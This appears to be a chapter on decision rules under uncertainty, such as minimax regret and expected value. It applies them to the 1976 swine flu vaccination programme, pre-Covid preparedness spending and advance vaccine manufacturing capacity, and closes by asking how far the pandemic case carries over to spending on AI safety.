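Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to vaccination as well as climate policy. In a 2010 article, he considers a planner who must choose how many people to vaccinate. The planner knows how many people fell ill at one past vaccination rate, and that vaccinating more people never makes the unvaccinated more likely to fall ill, but doesn't know how much it protects them. This is enough to rule out some vaccination rates, and the planner can then use minimax regret to choose among the rest.

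Suppose standard care saves 60% of patients with a new disease, while an untested drug might save anywhere from 50% to 80%. Giving everyone the drug risks a loss of 10 percentage points, and giving it to nobody risks a loss of 20. The minimax-regret choice is to give the drug to 20 / (20 + 10), or two thirds, of the patients, which limits the possible loss to 6.7 points.

Splitting the patients also produces evidence about which treatment is better, so doctors can then move everyone to it. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. Britain's RECOVERY trial began randomly assigning Covid-19 patients to treatments in March 2020. By June, its results showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

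Few pandemic policies produced such clear evidence. Manski wrote in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that people widely acknowledged the uncertainties in words but had not measured them well.

### The pandemic that never came

In February 1976 an influenza virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* puts American deaths in the 1918 pandemic at 546,000. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), a study of the government's response commissioned by the US health secretary, reports one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 infections at the base. Investigators found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

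The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but gave these figures only when Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed them afterwards. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and that the situation was "go or no go". President Gerald Ford soon announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

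Sencer and Millar (2006) give the insiders' account in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. The programme had a budget of $137 million. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the federal government protected them against claims for side effects, so the state again covered a risk that private firms would not. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks.

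No pandemic came, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in total, though later studies conflict on whether flu vaccines cause the syndrome. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer, and newspapers called the programme a fiasco.

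### Bad luck or a bad decision?

An adviser, the public health dean Reuel Stallones, explained the reasoning of March 1976 with a four-cell table. The government either vaccinates or doesn't, and a pandemic either comes or doesn't. Public health suffers avoidable harm only if a pandemic comes and nobody has been vaccinated. This is a regret table that assigns no loss to vaccination, so it would justify vaccinating everyone at any probability of a pandemic above zero. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg call the table simplistic.

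A rough calculation that includes costs is more informative. At today's prices the programme cost about $800 million, equivalent to 80 lives at $10 million each. A cautious assumption is that vaccinating everyone in advance would save 20,000 lives if a pandemic came, since the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed tens of thousands of Americans. Even if the probability of a pandemic were only 2%, the programme would save 400 lives in expectation, five times its cost, and it would break even at a probability of 0.4%.

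Besides vaccinating everyone or doing nothing, the government could have stockpiled the vaccine. Russell Alexander, another adviser, asked at the March meeting what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and got no answer. The CDC's staff had already dismissed stockpiling because immunity takes two weeks to develop and influenza could spread through a city in that time. Officials in sceptical states later said that they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months if the virus had reappeared.

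Waiting would have halved the cost if making the vaccine and giving it cost the same, but it would have saved fewer lives in a pandemic. The table shows the advantage, in lives, of vaccinating at once over waiting. For October, it assumes a 90% chance that a virus capable of causing a pandemic would have reappeared by then. Since it had not, the range of 2% to 20% falls to between 0.2% and 2.4%.

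| Date and share of the benefit kept by waiting | Low probability | High probability |
|---|---|---|
| March, half kept | +161 | +1,968 |
| March, 90% kept | +1 | +368 |
| October, half kept | −20 | +205 |
| October, 90% kept | −36 | +10 |

In March, vaccinating everyone is at least as good as waiting in every case, so expected value, maxmin and minimax regret all support it. By October, the choice depends on how fast the country could respond. If waiting keeps half the benefit, all three rules still favour vaccination. If it keeps 90%, expected value with equal weights and minimax regret both favour waiting, while maxmin still favours vaccination because it uses only the higher probability.

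Nobody knew about the side effect in March. If one in twenty cases were fatal and each of the others counted as a tenth of a death, the harm would be equivalent to about 65 deaths. That would be enough to make waiting better in October under every rule if waiting kept 90% of the benefit.

On these assumptions, the absence of a pandemic was ordinary luck, since even the higher estimate made that outcome four times as likely as a pandemic. Making the vaccine was a good decision, but committing in March to injecting it was a mistake, because only the order to the manufacturers was urgent. *Reflections* argues that Sencer could have tied the start of vaccination to a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Officials also had no figure to revise as the months passed without a case, because Sencer and his superior had proudly refused to put a number on the danger.

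Some of those involved disagree. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne (2006) defends the demand for immediate vaccination as based on the available science. Sencer and Millar write that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Their view of the March decision is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the programme lacked a rule for changing course.

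### Warnings before Covid-19

Before 2020 most governments made the opposite mistake and prepared too little, despite public warnings that included estimates of the losses. Summers noted in *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start* that the SARS epidemic of 2003 cost the world economy $30 billion in four months. Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Summers estimated the expected loss from influenza pandemics at about $500 billion a year, most of it from deaths. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine put expected economic losses at $60 billion a year and recommended spending $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

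Spending stayed far below the recommendation. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation counted $374 million of international aid for pandemic preparedness in 2019, less than 1% of all aid for health. Countries also spent their own money, but Shearer, Moss and colleagues (2020) noted in *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response*, published in January 2020, that national plans covered many possible measures, often without making clear when to use them.

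Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, cite estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, along with $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future earnings lost because schools closed.

The case for spending the $4.5 billion didn't depend on knowing that Covid-19 would come. If the money reduced expected losses by a tenth, it would save $6 billion a year by the commission's estimate and $50 billion by Summers and colleagues' estimate. The expected value rule supports the spending under both estimates. Minimax regret does too, because the government could waste $4.5 billion by spending but could miss a net gain of $45.5 billion by refusing. Maxmin supports the spending if it is sure to work but rejects it if it might achieve nothing.

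Refusing was therefore a bad decision under the first two rules, even if the next pandemic had been fifty years away. The best defence of the governments is that the spending might not have worked. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both went on to have more Covid-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them. But the spending breaks even if it removes 7.5% of the expected loss on the commission's figures, or 0.9% on the higher estimate.

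### Building vaccine capacity in advance

After Covid-19 appeared, it took about two years to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population. Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of the delay to expanding production, not to discovering or approving the vaccines. They propose building factories and supplies of materials before the next pandemic, which would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year to maintain. The world could then vaccinate 70% of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than if it invested only after the pandemic began.

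To value the head start, they needed to know how often pandemics happen. Marani, Katul and colleagues had collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600 for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They measured intensity as yearly deaths as a share of the world's population, and found that its distribution has a fat tail. Among severe epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

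With a tail that fat, the average intensity would be infinite without an upper limit, so Glennerster and colleagues cut the distribution off at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, based on the highest estimate for the 1918 pandemic. They then added the value of lives lost, at $1.3 million each, to the losses of output and schooling. The expected loss is $712 billion a year, almost three quarters of it from deaths.

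The table shows how the assumptions affect this loss and the gain from investing in advance. The gain is a present value that covers only the next serious pandemic.

| Assumption | Expected yearly loss (billion dollars) | Net gain from investing early (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 712 | 504 |
| Pandemics half as likely | 356 | 293 |
| Pandemics twice as likely | 1,165 | 749 |
| No cut-off below human extinction | 1,486 | 1,255 |
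| Life valued at $1 million | 592 | 399 |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 4% | 2,136 | 1,045 |

Early investment is better in every row, so it is the best choice under expected value, maxmin and minimax regret. But the table changes only one assumption at a time, which makes the result look more robust than it is. Suppose pandemics are half as likely, vaccines prevent less of the harm, fewer of the factories suit the successful vaccines, lives are valued at $1 million and the discount rate is 6%. If these effects multiply, the gain falls but is still roughly $73 billion. Waiting would become better only if the probability of a pandemic fell to a twentieth of the baseline.

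Drug companies have little reason to build this capacity. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to make one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Countries can also hope to benefit from one another's factories, though the United States would still gain $61 billion from its own programme.

Governments have funded only a small part of the preparedness that these calculations support. In 2021 a panel appointed by the G20 countries called for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. In 2023 the European Union agreed to pay manufacturers up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses, under 1% of the capacity that Glennerster and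 colleagues propose. The United States cut back in August 2025, when its health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds showed that money that arrives after an outbreak is a poor substitute for money spent on preparing. Jones compares spending on AI safety with the 4% of GDP that it cost to respond to a pandemic, which is many times the cost of preparing for one.

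### Where the comparison with AI fails

The strong case for vaccine capacity doesn't carry over to AI, mainly because epidemics, unlike AI catastrophes, have a long record. That record still leaves room for error. Marani and colleagues originally estimated that a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 should occur about once in 59 years. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and Glennerster and colleagues, using revised figures, get once in 105 years. Their figure corresponds to about 7.6 million deaths, but for the 21.3 million deaths they list elsewhere in the article, their formula gives about once in 215 years. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly four, compared with a factor of a hundred between the highest and lowest probabilities in the shared example.

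Even this record covers only natural epidemics. Forecasters can't use it to estimate how often someone will engineer a pandemic, with or without the help of AI, so they have much the same problem as forecasters of AI catastrophe.

Vaccine capacity also reduces the losses from a disaster, as the homeowner's sprinklers do, while most AI safety work tries to prevent the disaster. Ambiguity aversion therefore strengthens the case for vaccine capacity, but its effect on the case for AI safety spending depends on how well the work succeeds in the scenarios where AI is most dangerous.

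The tools of pandemic policy have been tested in trials. About 70% of vaccine projects have failed in clinical trials over the past two decades, so planners can fund several candidates at once and budget for the failures. In 1976, months before vaccination began, field trials showed that a single dose of the swine flu vaccine didn't protect children. Developers can test whether a safety method works on present AI models, but not whether it will work on a system that could escape human control.

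Doctors can split patients between two treatments and adopt the one that works better, and governments can learn from each pandemic how to prepare for the next. But humanity can't try two levels of precaution against extinction and compare the results. Smaller AI accidents may provide some evidence if they have the same causes as the catastrophe people fear.

Some pandemic spending would directly reduce the harm from misuse of AI. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a virus, factories able to supply vaccines for most of the world within six months would reduce the deaths. Natural epidemics already justify building those factories, so a government can build them without first settling how likely an AI catastrophe is.
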